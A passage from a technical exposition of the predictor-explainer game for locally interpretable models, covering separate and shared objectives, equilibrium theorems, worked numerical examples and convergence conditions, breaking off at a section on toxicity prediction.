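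This objection applies only partly to the predictor-explainer game. With linear explainers and squared error, the discrepancy is a convex function of the predictor's outputs, so suitable weights exist, although each neighbourhood may need its own. They are not guaranteed to exist for tree explainers, or for predictors that are neural networks, whose outputs depend on their parameters in a non-convex way. Ramirez and colleagues also restrict their argument to requirements that are non-negotiable. $\lambda$ works well enough for someone who would merely prefer a predictor that is easier to explain, but an auditor who must vouch for every local explanation has a much better reason to want $\delta$.

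### Separate objectives

In the *separate-objective game*, the explainers minimise the same local discrepancies as before, and the predictor minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \mathcal{L}(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \, d\big(f(x_i), \hat{g}_{x_i}(x_i)\big) \Big]$$

The predictor's penalty no longer averages over the neighbourhood. At each $x_i$, the predictor has to match only the explainer fitted around $x_i$, and only at $x_i$ itself. The penalty therefore no longer directly constrains the predictor in the rest of the neighbourhood.

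The separate-objective game also gives up the common objective. In the published version of the 2019 paper, Lee and colleagues remark that it "cannot be written as a single minimization problem". This is because influence between two points can run in only one direction. Let $x_j$ be a neighbour of $x_i$. The explainer at $x_i$ depends on $f(x_j)$, because $x_j$ is one of the points it fits, but the predictor's penalty at $x_j$ does not involve the explainer at $x_i$. If both players were minimising one function, any term that linked $f(x_j)$ to that explainer would affect both players' choices. Without a common function, no single number falls with every move, so it isn't obvious that an equilibrium exists or is unique.

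Training alternates between the players:

1. Run the predictor on a batch of training examples and on their neighbours.
2. For each example $x_i$, fit an explainer from scratch to the predictor's outputs on $\mathcal{B}(x_i)$.
3. Evaluate each explainer at its own centre and store the result as a fixed number.
4. Change the predictor's parameters slightly, so as to lower the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the deviation from the stored numbers.
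5. Take the next batch and fit new explainers, since the predictor has changed.

In the bearing experiments, Lee and colleagues fitted the explainers by ridge regression in step 2 and updated the predictor in step 4 with Adam, a standard optimiser, using batches of 128 sequences and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. In every round, the explainers therefore reach their best response, while the predictor takes only one small step towards its own. To save time, the 2018 experiments applied the penalty to only 10% of the sequences in each batch.

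Because step 3 stores the explainers' values, training never has to differentiate through the fitting procedure. The explainers can therefore be decision trees, whose splits change abruptly as the data change, as well as linear functions. In the shared-objective game, where step 3 would store each explainer's values on its whole neighbourhood, treating those values as fixed still gives the exact gradient for smoothly fitted explainers such as linear ones. The fitted explainer already minimises the penalty, so a slight change in it leaves the penalty unchanged to first order.

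In the separate-objective game, the shortcut changes which game the players play. A predictor that anticipated the explainer's response could reduce its penalty at $x_i$ by adjusting its outputs at neighbouring points, which would move the explainer towards $f(x_i)$. That would make the predictor the leader in a leader-follower game. With stored values, the predictor cannot use this strategy, and each player responds only to the other's latest move.

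The predictor and the explainers can use different measures of deviation. In the task where the predictor encodes each molecule as a normal distribution, Lee and colleagues penalise the predictor with the Kullback–Leibler divergence but fit the explainer trees by squared error on the means and variances, because squared error is easier to optimise.

### Who sees what, and why

In the separate-objective game, the explainer gets more information than the predictor. The explainer at $x_i$ uses the predictor's outputs on the whole neighbourhood, while the predictor gets back a single value, $\hat{g}_{x_i}(x_i)$. On the bearing data, a full window has 19 steps, so its explainer uses 19 outputs to produce one feedback value. Each forecast has 20 steps, so the predictor gets 20 comparisons per sequence. In the shared-objective game, it would get one for every point in every window, or 290 per sequence.

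Lee and colleagues say that the players have different *information sets*. In game theory, the term normally applies to games played in turns, where it means a set of situations that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. For example, a poker player who holds two kings has to act the same way whatever cards the opponent holds, so all those possible deals form one information set. Here, a player's "information set" is just the list of function values that appear in its objective. The training program has access to every output of every function, so the predictor's view is narrow only because its objective was designed that way.

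Both papers give reasons for not training the predictor on the shared objective. One is the amount of computation, since that objective compares the predictor with every explainer at every point of every neighbourhood. Another is that neighbourhoods differ in size. Graphics processors are fast when they apply the same operation to many arrays of the same shape, but windows of 10, 11 and 19 steps have different shapes. As Lee and colleagues point out in the 2018 paper, this is a problem for training the predictor but not for fitting the explainers, which are independent of one another.

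The remaining reason is fairness between points. In the shared-objective game, a point in several neighbourhoods receives a penalty from each, and those penalties can conflict. A point in many neighbourhoods may also be penalised more than a point in few. Lee and colleagues wanted an even penalty, which the separate-objective game provides by giving each point exactly one term with weight $\lambda$.

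### A neighbourhood that looks straight from its centre

A single value gives the predictor little feedback. The following calculation, which again comes from neither paper, shows what it can miss. Let $f(t) = t^3$ at the five inputs $t = -2, -1, 0, 1, 2$, and let the explainers be straight lines. Each input's neighbourhood contains all the inputs within two steps of it.

The explainer at $t = 0$ is fitted to all five points. The predictor's outputs are −8, −1, 0, 1 and 8, and the best line through them has slope 3.4. The residuals are −1.2, 2.4, 0, −2.4 and 1.2, which gives a mean squared discrepancy of 2.88. But the gap at the centre is zero, so the predictor receives no penalty at $t = 0$ in the separate-objective game, even though its outputs in the region are not linear.

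The other four points are the centres of their own neighbourhoods, and there the explainers do disagree with the predictor:

| $t$ | $f(t)$ | Points the explainer fits | Explainer's value at $t$ | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −8 | −2 to 0 | −7 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 to 1 | −3.4 | 5.76 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 to 2 | 3.4 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 to 2 | 7 | 1 |

The penalty pushes $f(1)$ up towards 3.4 and $f(2)$ down towards 7, with the mirror image on the left. These changes also make $f$ straighter around zero. If every output moves a quarter of the way to its explainer's value, the discrepancy of the central neighbourhood falls from 2.88 to 1.66. The overlap between neighbourhoods therefore has part of the effect that the averaged penalty has in the shared-objective game.

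The zero at the centre follows from symmetry. When the inputs are evenly spaced and the centre lies in the middle, the least-squares line always passes through the average output there, which is also the value a constant explainer would return. For complete windows of this kind, the predictor therefore receives the same feedback whether the explainers are lines or constants, and the feedback differs only in the shortened windows near the ends. This applies to explainers that are functions of time, but those in the bearing experiments are functions of past measurements, which have no such symmetry.

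A penalty at neighbouring centres doesn't always make the predictor straighter, either. Suppose the curve $t^3$ continues a long way in both directions, so that nearly all windows are complete. The explainer at $t$ then returns $t^3 + 6t$, and the penalty pushes each output by an amount proportional to $t$. This adds a straight line to $f$, which tilts the curve but leaves every discrepancy unchanged. The curve is also hard to straighten under the shared objective, because the pulls from the five explainers at each point cancel. In both games, any straightening has to start from the ends of the series.

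### Condensing the shared feedback

With squared error, much of the computational case against the shared objective disappears. A result in the 2019 paper, Lemma 4, shows that the predictor doesn't need a separate comparison with each explainer. The following objective leads to the same equilibrium as the shared-objective game:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \mathcal{L}(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \bar{N}_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar{g}_i\big)^2 \Big]$$

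Here $\bar{N}_i$ is the sum of $1/m_j$ over all the neighbourhoods $j$ that contain $x_i$, and $\bar{g}_i$ is the average of their explainers' values at $x_i$, weighted by $1/m_j$. Explainers with smaller neighbourhoods therefore get more weight, and the predictor's objective has only one penalty term per point.

The idea behind the lemma is easy to see with two explainers. If one returns 2 at some point and the other returns 4, the combined penalty on an output $f$ is

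$$(f-2)^2 + (f-4)^2 = 2(f-3)^2 + 2$$

The final 2 measures how much the explainers disagree with each other. The predictor cannot change it while the explainers are held fixed, so penalising the predictor's squared distance from both 2 and 4 has the same effect as penalising its squared distance from 3 twice as heavily. Conflicting penalties are therefore somewhat less of a concern under squared error, because together they draw the predictor towards the average of the explainers' values.

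In the cubic example, four explainers cover the point $t = 1$, with neighbourhoods of 4, 5, 4 and 3 points. Their values at that point are 2.2, 3.4, 3.4 and 3, respectively. The weighted average of these values is 2.98, and $\bar{N}_i$ is 1.03. The two games have the same form but different targets and weights. The shared objective pulls $f(1)$ towards 2.98 with weight $1.03\lambda$, while the separate-objective game pulls it towards 3.4 with weight $\lambda$.

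The proof changes the order of a sum. The original objective adds up each explainer's errors over its neighbourhood, whereas the lemma groups the errors by point, adding up those of all the explainers that cover it. This requires neighbourhoods to be symmetric, meaning that if $x_j$ is in the neighbourhood of $x_i$, then $x_i$ is in the neighbourhood of $x_j$. Time windows and similarity thresholds satisfy this condition, but neighbourhoods made of the ten nearest points would not, because an outlier is often not among the nearest points of its own nearest neighbours. The lemma also requires the neighbourhoods together to cover exactly the training inputs, and the task loss to be differentiable.

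The factor $\bar{N}_i$ shows how uneven the shared penalty is. With the window sizes of the bearing experiments, it is 0.72 for the first and last forecast steps and 1.34 for the two middle ones. The penalty is nearly twice as strong in the middle of the forecast as at the ends, so Lee and colleagues were right to be concerned about uneven regularisation for their own data. Rescaling the terms would correct this, but the result would no longer be the shared objective.

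In practice, the main processor fits the explainers and averages their values, and the graphics processor that trains the predictor receives one number per point. Lee and colleagues measured the training speed on the bearing data:

| Version | Sequences per second |
|---|---|
| Separate objectives | 20.6 |
| Shared objective, computed directly | 14.6 |
| Shared objective, using Lemma 4 | 20.4 |

The shared objective takes about 41% more time per sequence when computed directly, but only about 1% more with the lemma. The 290 comparisons per sequence add less time than their number might suggest, presumably because most of the time goes into running the recurrent network and fitting the explainers, which both games require. These measurements come from a single task, and the gap could be larger where neighbourhoods are bigger or vary more.

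The lemma fails for other kinds of deviation, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. With absolute differences, for example, two explainers that return 2 and 4 give a penalty of $|f-2| + |f-4|$, which equals 2 for any $f$ between 2 and 4, so the penalty does not favour 3. The toxicity task uses absolute differences, so the shared objective has to be computed in full there. For squared error, speed is no longer a strong reason to use separate objectives, but they still offer even weighting and a simpler program.

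### A predictor that outputs its own coefficients

So far, the predictor has been a function whose inner workings play no part in the game. The exception is the "explicit" variant in the 2018 paper, the predictor mentioned earlier whose networks output new weights and a new offset at every step. Its mean for the next measurement is

$$\hat{\theta}_0(x_{1:i}) + \hat{\theta}_1(x_{1:i})\, x_i + \hat{\theta}_2(x_{1:i})\, x_{i-1} + \dots + \hat{\theta}_K(x_{1:i})\, x_{i-K+1}$$

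A user could read the weights directly, without fitting anything.

Many different coefficients give the same prediction. If the last measurement was 2 and the prediction is 10, the network could have used a weight of 5 and no offset, a weight of 3 and an offset of 4, or a weight of 0 and an offset of 10. In the last case, the measurement would appear to have had no influence, even though the network may have computed the offset from it.

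Lee and colleagues discourage this with separate discrepancies for the weighted part, written $\hat{\theta}_{AR}$, and the offset:

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}_{AR}} \frac{1}{2\varepsilon+1} \sum_{i'=i-\varepsilon}^{i+\varepsilon} \big\lVert \hat{\theta}_{AR}(x_{1:i'}) - g(x_{1:i'}) \big\rVert^2 \;+\; \min_{c} \frac{1}{2\varepsilon+1} \sum_{i'=i-\varepsilon}^{i+\varepsilon} \big\lVert \hat{\theta}_0(x_{1:i'}) - c \big\rVert^2$$

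The first explainer is an autoregressive function with no offset, and the second is a constant vector $c$. A network that predicts entirely through the offset now incurs a penalty, because an offset that follows the data up and down is far from constant. The predictor's objective can take either the shared or the separate form, and the experiments used the separate one.

The results below are for the stock-price data. "Deviation" is the root mean square gap between the predictor and the explainers, added over the two parts. "Variation" is the average change in the coefficients from one step to the next.

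| Explicit predictor | Forecast error | Deviation | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without explainers | 0.01475 | 0.00754 | 0.917 |
| Trained in the game | 0.01479 | 0.00531 | 0.737 |

The game reduced the deviation by about 30% and the variation by about 20%, and the forecast error rose by 0.3%. The first of the two discrepancies constrains the network only weakly, because the windows in this experiment are too short to determine the autoregressive weights. The second is a proper test, because constants need only two points. The fall in variation is also informative, since for the explicit predictor it describes the network's own coefficients instead of those of a fitted explainer.

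Even so, the coefficients change a lot from step to step. One possible cause is that the first discrepancy compares the value of the weighted part with the explainer's value, not the weights themselves. If the last two measurements were 2 and 3, weights of 3 and 0 would give a weighted part of 6, and so would weights of 0 and 2. A network could switch between these pairs from one step to the next without increasing its penalty, but the explanation it displays would change completely.

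## Equilibrium predictors: what the training settles on

In either game, training can only settle on a predictor that is a best response to explainers fitted to that predictor. In 2019, Lee and colleagues derived the form of such a predictor for linear explainers, with Theorem 2 covering the two games and Theorem 3 the uniform constraint. The predictor is always a player in these equilibria, whereas in *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) it is fixed and only the explainers play.

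The theorems rest on five assumptions:

- A1: the predictor can take any value at each training input, whatever its values elsewhere
- A2: the task loss and the deviation are both squared errors
- A3: every neighbourhood contains the same number of points, $m$
- A4: if one point is in another's neighbourhood, the reverse also holds
- A5: the neighbourhoods together contain the training inputs and nothing else

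Lee and colleagues include A3 and A4 only to simplify the formulas. A1 matters most because it reduces the search for a function to choosing $N$ separate numbers. They also write that the results generalise to their applications, but this can be only loosely true. The toxicity task uses absolute differences and a cross-entropy loss, so A2 fails and the exact formulas don't hold.

### Both games smooth the labels

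In the separate-objective game, once the explainers are fixed, the output $f(x_i)$ appears in only two terms of the predictor's objective:

$$(f(x_i) - y_i)^2 + \lambda\,\big(f(x_i) - \hat{g}_{x_i}(x_i)\big)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives an average of the label, with weight 1, and the explainer's value, with weight $\lambda$. The explainer's value depends on $f$ in turn. Let $X_i$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs in the neighbourhood of $x_i$, and $f(X_i)$ the list of the predictor's outputs on them. The least-squares weights are $X_i^\dagger f(X_i)$, where $X_i^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of $X_i$. Substituting them gives the first half of Theorem 2:

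$$f_A(x_i) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\Big[\,y_i + \lambda\,\big(X_i^\dagger f_A(X_i)\big)^\top x_i\Big]$$

In the shared-objective game, $f(x_i)$ also appears in the penalty of every other neighbourhood that contains $x_i$. By A4 these are the neighbourhoods centred on its own neighbours, and by A3 there are $m$ of them in all, each with weight $\lambda/m$. The same derivative now gives

$$f_S(x_i) = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\Big[\,y_i + \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{x_j \in \mathcal{B}(x_i)} \big(X_j^\dagger f_S(X_j)\big)^\top x_i\Big]$$

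The predictor is on both sides, so these are fixed-point equations, but they are linear and a computer can solve them directly. Write $f$ and $y$ for the lists of all outputs and all labels. Let $H$ be the matrix that maps the outputs to each explainer's value at its own centre, and $S$ the matrix that maps them to the average, at each point, of all the explainers that cover it. The equilibria solve

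$$\big((1+\lambda)I - \lambda H\big) f_A = y, \qquad \big((1+\lambda)I - \lambda S\big) f_S = y$$

When these equations have a unique solution, each equilibrium output is a weighted sum of the labels, and doubling every label doubles every output.

Statisticians have long used matrices closely related to $H$ and $S$. Local linear regression estimates a curve by fitting a line around each data point, and the usual estimate keeps only the line's value at the centre. Huang and Chen (2008), in *Analysis of variance, coefficient of determination and $F$-test for local polynomial regression*, point out that the matrix for this estimate, which corresponds to $H$, is not symmetric. They construct a symmetric alternative, $H^*$, which corresponds to $S$ and averages the values of all the local lines at each point. Regression fits its lines once, to the labels, whereas the explainers in the game fit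 a predictor that is responding to them.

### Four points on a ring

The following example is in neither paper. Four points lie on a ring, and each point's neighbourhood is itself and the two points beside it. The labels are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and $\lambda = 1$. Each explainer is a constant, so it returns the average of the predictor's three outputs in its neighbourhood.

| | Point labelled 4 | Each of its two neighbours | Opposite point |
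|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate objectives | 2.63 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Shared objective | 2.59 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Constraint, $\delta = 8/9$ | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Constraint, $\delta \ge 32/9$ | 4 | 0 | 0 |

We can check the first entry for separate objectives, 2.63. The explainer returns $(2.63 + 0.57 + 0.57)/3 = 1.26$ at that point, and the average of 1.26 and the label 4 is 2.63.

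Both games lower the peak and raise the other outputs, and in both the four outputs still add up to 4. The games differ most at the point opposite the peak, where the output is twice as high under the shared objective. Lee and colleagues described this effect in 2018. They wrote that for constant explainers, both predictors are repeated averages of the labels with decay rate $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, but the averaging kernel (the weights given to nearby labels) "evolves" twice as fast in the shared game.

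The claim becomes clearer when we write the equilibria as sums. For constant explainers $S = H^2$, because the average of all the explainers covering a point is an average of averages. Solving the two equations then gives

$$f_A = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \Big(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\Big)^k H^k y, \qquad f_S = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \Big(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\Big)^k H^{2k} y$$

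Successive terms have the same weights in both sums, but the shared game applies the average twice each time. On the ring, the label 4 contributes as follows:

| Term | Neighbours, separate | Opposite, separate | Neighbours, shared | Opposite, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $k=1$ | 0.33 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| $k=2$ | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| All later terms | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

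With separate objectives, each averaging step moves the label only one place around the ring, so the label first reaches the opposite point in the third term. "Twice as fast" therefore describes how far a label spreads per term, not how long training takes.

Golub (2018), in *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses*, describes a coordination game on a network in which each player wants to be close to both its own ideal action and the average action of its neighbours. If we treat each output as a player, the ring is such a game, in which each output equals 0.6 times its label plus 0.2 times each neighbour's output. Golub shows that the equilibrium is unique as long as players give some weight to their ideals. If they care only about matching each other, any action shared by all players is an equilibrium. As the weight on ideals shrinks towards zero, the equilibrium approaches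 one particular common action. On the ring, all four outputs approach the average label, 1, as $\lambda$ grows.

### With lines, the shared game can distort less

With straight-line explainers, the shared game does not always smooth more heavily. Huang and Chen found that the systematic error of the usual local linear estimate grows with the square of the window's width, while that of their symmetric version grows with the fourth power. For narrow windows, the symmetric version therefore distorts a smooth curve much less, but its variance is 10% or 38% higher, depending on how the window weights its points.

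A parabola shows the consequence for the two games. Suppose the labels are $y = t^2$ on a long series of evenly spaced points, with five points in each window. Far from the ends, the line fitted around $t$ has the value $t^2 + 2$ at its centre, because the average of the five outputs is higher than the middle one. In the separate-objective game, every output is therefore pulled upwards, and the equilibrium is $t^2 + 2\lambda$. This curve fits the labels worse than $t^2$ does and is no straighter. In the shared game, the values at $t$ of the five lines that cover it average exactly $t^2$, so their pulls cancel and the predictor returns the labels.

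Someone training for local linearity would want neither outcome, but the shared game at least does no harm here. Lee and colleagues made their claim about the kernels only for constant explainers, and it should not be extended to other explainers.

### The uniform constraint clips the labels

Theorem 3 describes a different kind of predictor. With $\hat{g}_{x_j}$ again the best linear explainer for the neighbourhood of $x_j$, it reads

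$$f_U(x_i) = \begin{cases} \alpha_i & \text{if } y_i < \alpha_i \\ \beta_i & \text{if } y_i > \beta_i \\ y_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the largest of several lower bounds and $\beta_i$ the smallest of several upper bounds. Each neighbourhood $\mathcal{B}(x_j)$ that contains $x_i$ supplies one of each:

$$\hat{g}_{x_j}(x_i) \pm \sqrt{\delta m - \sum_{x_k \in \mathcal{B}(x_j) \setminus \{x_i\}} \big(f_U(x_k) - \hat{g}_{x_j}(x_k)\big)^2}$$

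A neighbourhood of $m$ points may have a total squared error of at most $\delta m$. The sum under the root is the other points' share of that error, so the square root is the largest distance from the explainer still allowed at $x_i$. If the label lies within every such range, the predictor returns the label. Otherwise it returns the nearest permitted value.

On the ring, the labels have a discrepancy of $32/9$ in the three neighbourhoods that contain the 4, and zero in the other. Any margin of at least $32/9$ therefore leaves the labels unchanged. The games have no such threshold, as the earlier three-region example showed for the shared objective.

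Lee and colleagues prove the theorem one output at a time. They take an optimal $f_U$ and fix its explainers and all its outputs except $f_U(x_i)$. Setting $f_U(x_i)$ to any value between $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ keeps every neighbourhood within the margin, and refitting the explainers afterwards cannot increase the discrepancies. If $f_U(x_i)$ were not the value in this range closest to $y_i$, moving it there would reduce the task loss, so $f_U$ would not be optimal.

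This argument shows that an optimal predictor must satisfy the condition. It doesn't show that a predictor satisfying the condition is optimal, because a better one may require several outputs to move together. With $\delta = 8/9$ on the ring, consider outputs of the form $(c+2, c, c, c)$. The gap of 2 uses up the margin in all three neighbourhoods that contain the first point. Raising the first output alone would break the limit, and so would lowering any of the others alone. Every $c$ from 0 to 2 therefore satisfies Theorem 3, but the task losses differ:

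| Outputs | Task loss |
|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |
| (2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 3 |
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 4 |
| (4, 2, 2, 2) | 12 |

Only the second is optimal, but a program that adjusted one output at a time could stop at (2, 0, 0, 0) and never find it. Mirror-prox, the method Lee and colleagues propose for this criterion, updates all outputs at once and doesn't have this problem. With linear explainers and squared error, the permitted predictors form a convex set, so the optimum exists and is unique even though Theorem 3 doesn't identify it.

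### Existence, uniqueness and convergence

For the shared-objective game with linear explainers, the situation is equally good. Its objective is convex in the outputs and the explainers' weights together, and strictly convex in the outputs, so there is exactly one equilibrium predictor. Exact alternating updates also reach it. In each round, every explainer gives its best response to the current predictor, and the predictor then gives its best response to them:

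$$f \;\leftarrow\; \frac{y + \lambda S f}{1+\lambda}$$

Whether such a process converges depends on the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales vectors whose direction it doesn't change. The eigenvalues of $S$ all lie between 0 and 1, so each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by at most $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. *A new Kernel Regression approach for Robustified $L_2$ Boosting* (2022) gives the same range for the related matrix $H^*$, and adds that at least two of its eigenvalues equal 1 when the local fits are lines. This makes sense because local linear fits leave constants and straight lines unchanged.

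In the separate-objective game, $H$ takes the place of $S$. Lee and colleagues concede that existence and uniqueness are "not obvious" here. Theorem 2 gives an equation that every equilibrium must satisfy, but it doesn't establish that there is an equilibrium or that training finds it. The matrix form makes both questions easy to state. There is exactly one equilibrium predictor unless $(1+\lambda)/\lambda$ happens to be an eigenvalue of $H$. Exact alternating updates converge from every starting point if and only if

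$$\lambda\,\rho(H) < 1 + \lambda$$

where the spectral radius $\rho(H)$ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of $H$.

For constant explainers, each row of $H$ is an average, so $\rho(H) = 1$ and the condition holds for every $\lambda$. On the ring, two rounds starting from the labels give (2.67, 0.56, 0.22, 0.56), which is within 0.04 of the equilibrium. Convergence also doesn't depend on the order in which the outputs respond. *Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (2021) proves that best responses always converge to a unique equilibrium if the matrix of absolute weights that players put on each other has a spectral radius below 1. The spectral radius here is 0.4. At exactly 1, best responses can cycle.

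Linear explainers are harder because they can extrapolate. A fitted plane can give some of the outputs negative weight, and its value at the centre can then be further from zero than all the outputs it was fitted to. This usually doesn't prevent convergence. For example, when straight lines are fitted to the five inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with windows reaching two steps either way, the spectral radius is exactly 1 despite the one-sided windows at the ends, so the updates converge for every $\lambda$. But four points are enough for a counterexample. If the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 3) lie on the ring in that order, and the explainers are linear functions of the two coordinates without an offset, then $\rho(H) \approx 1.128$ and the condition fails for $\lambda$ above about 7.83.

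Suppose all four labels are zero and $\lambda = 10$. The only equilibrium is then to return zero everywhere, which gives no task loss and no discrepancy. But if the predictor starts at (1, −1, 0.59, −0.59), each explainer's value at its centre is about 13% further from zero than the predictor's output. The predictor then moves to the point ten elevenths of the way from the label to that value, which is 2.5% further from zero than where it started. After 28 rounds, its outputs have doubled. Smaller steps would slow this growth but not stop it, because every step points away from the equilibrium. In the shared game with the same points, the predictor's outputs would go to zero.

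The example is contrived, and we can't judge from four points on a ring how common the problem is. A general bound rules it out when the penalty is weak. Each row of $H$ is a row of a least-squares projection, so its squared entries add up to at most 1 and their absolute values to at most $\sqrt{m}$. The spectral radius of $H$ is therefore also at most $\sqrt{m}$, and the updates always converge if $\lambda(\sqrt{m} - 1) < 1$. For neighbourhoods of 19 points, like the full windows on the bearing data, this holds for every $\lambda$ below about 0.3. The 2018 experiments used values up to 10, which the bound does not cover.

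The counterexample has a unique equilibrium, but the updates diverge from it, so uniqueness does not guarantee convergence. The literature on network games offers several tests for uniqueness alone. *A variational inequality framework for network games* (2017) gives sufficient conditions for games with quadratic costs, including one that covers games an earlier test does not. Lee and colleagues don't use any of these conditions, although they could have computed the eigenvalues of $H$ for a given dataset.

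### Degenerate fits and the ridge remedy

Lee and colleagues do discuss a different failure of uniqueness. If a neighbourhood has too few distinct points to determine an explainer's weights, infinitely many explainers fit equally well. Theorem 2 then uses the one with the smallest weights, because the pseudo-inverse returns that one. They suggest ridge regression, whose penalty $\alpha \lVert \theta \rVert^2$ on the weights $\theta$ ensures a single solution and, they say, gives "a stable equilibrium".

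This kind of degeneracy does not harm the predictor. As they note in their proof, all the best-fitting explainers have the same values on the neighbourhood, and the predictor gets no other feedback. But the explanation a user would read can change. With inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2), for example, the weights (3, 0) and (0, 3) give identical outputs but opposite accounts of which feature matters. Ridge regression gives both features the same weight, slightly below 1.5.

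A unique fit for each explainer doesn't guarantee that the whole game is stable. Ridge regression stabilises it only when the penalty is strong enough for the scale of the inputs. In the four-point counterexample, a penalty of strength 1, the default in the software Lee and colleagues used, lowers the spectral radius from 1.128 to 0.95, so the updates converge for every $\lambda$. But if we multiply all the coordinates by ten, as in converting centimetres to millimetres, the same penalty is relatively weaker. The spectral radius is then 1.11, and the updates are again unstable for large $\lambda$.

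### Is the equilibrium stable, unlike that of a GAN?

The 2018 paper claims that the equilibrium is "stable in contrast to GANs", but gives no proof. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a network that produces artificial data and another that tries to distinguish them from real data, and each gains what the other loses. In the simplest game of this kind, one player chooses $a$ to lower the product $ab$ and the other chooses $b$ to raise it. If $a$ and $b$ both start at zero, they stay there, but from any other starting point, simultaneous gradient steps make them spiral outwards.

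The shared-objective game cannot behave like this, because each player's best response lowers the same sum, so the claim is right for that game. It is also right for separate objectives with constant explainers, but the counterexample shows that it is false for separate objectives in general. The 2018 experiments used separate objectives with linear explainers. In the counterexample, all the objectives reward agreement between the predictor and the explainers, but the game is still unstable because each explainer overshoots and the predictor follows.

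The uniform constraint resembles a GAN more closely than either game does, because the Lagrange multipliers raise the sum that the predictor lowers. Plain simultaneous gradient steps can cycle in such problems, which is a good reason to use mirror-prox.

### A predictor that moves first

The equilibria so far assume that the predictor takes the explainers' current values as given. In the leader-follower version of the separate-objective game, it would instead minimise

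$$\sum_{i=1}^N \Big[ (f(x_i) - y_i)^2 + \lambda \big(f(x_i) - (Hf)_i\big)^2 \Big]$$

with $Hf$ changing as $f$ changes. On the ring with $\lambda = 1$, the result is (2.74, 0.64, −0.02, 0.64) instead of (2.63, 0.57, 0.23, 0.57).

Part of the reason is that the penalty for deviating from the explainers is now smaller. If the predictor raises its first output by 1, the explainer there rises by a third, so the gap between them grows by only two thirds. Each output also affects neighbouring explainers. At the two points beside the peak, the outputs are lower than the explainers' values, so lowering the output at the opposite point narrows both gaps by bringing those explainers down. This pulls the opposite output below zero, although no label is negative.

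| On the ring, $\lambda = 1$ | Predictor's objective | Sum of the four local discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| Separate objectives, simultaneous | 5.17 | 3.21 |
| Separate objectives, predictor leads | 5.02 | 3.87 |
| Shared objective, either order | 5.65 | 2.99 |

The first column uses the separate-objective formula throughout, so the numbers are comparable. Moving first improves the predictor's own objective by 3% but increases the sum of the discrepancies by 20%.

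The shared-objective predictor scores worst in the first column because it minimises a different sum. It is also the easiest of the three to explain across whole neighbourhoods. In the shared game, the result is (2.59, 0.47, 0.47, 0.47) regardless of the order of moves, because a predictor that anticipates the explainers' response still minimises the same sum as they do.

One advantage of leading is that the leader's objective always has exactly one minimum, even in the four-point counterexample, because it is strictly convex in the outputs for any linear explainers and any $\lambda$. To find this minimum, a training program would have to differentiate through the fitting of the explainers. Lee and colleagues avoid this by storing the explainers' values.

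### When the predictor is a neural network

A neural network violates A1. All its outputs depend on the same weights, so a training step that raises the output at one point also changes it at others. The bearing training set has about 170,000 sequences, each with 20 forecast steps and four channels, which makes about 13.6 million outputs. A network with layers of 128 units has far fewer weights than that and cannot set each output separately. It may therefore be unable to reach the equilibrium of Theorem 2.

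Convexity is also lost, because the squared error is convex in the outputs but usually not in the weights. Suppose a network outputs the product $uv$ of its two weights and the label is 4. At $u = v = 0$, changing either weight alone leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is zero and training stops, even though the output should be 4.

Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium*, study games in which players choose weights but their losses depend only on the resulting outputs. They assume that the game is *monotone* in the outputs, a condition that extends convexity to several players. Let $G(p)$ be the list of slopes of the players' losses, each taken with respect to that player's own choice, when their choices are $p$. The game is monotone if any two sets of choices $p$ and $q$ satisfy

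$$(p - q)^\top \big(G(p) - G(q)\big) \ge 0$$

For such games they prove that a specially adjusted gradient method converges. The ring game with constant explainers is monotone once we multiply the explainers' losses by $\lambda$, which doesn't change their choices, but the four-point counterexample with $\lambda = 10$ is not monotone. The proof also requires that small changes in the weights can produce any small change in the outputs. The bearing network has too few weights to meet this requirement, and Sakos and colleagues warn that spurious equilibria can appear when it isn't met.

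*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves that ordinary alternating gradient steps converge, but only in zero-sum games between two-layer networks whose width grows with the cube of the number of training examples. The toxicity dataset has 7,831 examples, and the cube of that is about $4.8 \times 10^{11}$. The paper also notes that games between networks may have no equilibrium, and that gradient methods can cycle or diverge, although they often converge in practice. The predictor-explainer game is not zero-sum, so neither the guarantee nor the warnings directly apply to it.

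In the shared-objective game, a sufficiently small gradient step lowers the common sum, so training cannot cycle, though it may stop at a poor solution. The separate-objective game has no such guarantee. The way a network couples its outputs can destabilise an equilibrium that would be stable if each output could move independently. In both games, the equations determine the predictor only at the training inputs. How it behaves between them, and how well an explainer fits it there, depends on the network.

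## Experiments with the predictor-explainer game

A neural network may not reach the equilibria described in the theorems, so only experiments can show what training produces. In 2018, Lee and colleagues tested the game on share prices and the vibrations of machine bearings. In 2019, Lee and colleagues tested it on the bearings again and on two tasks involving molecules. The predictors were recurrent and graph networks typical of those years. On each task, they compared the network trained in the game with the same network trained without it, to which they fitted explainers only at test time.

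### Predicting toxicity

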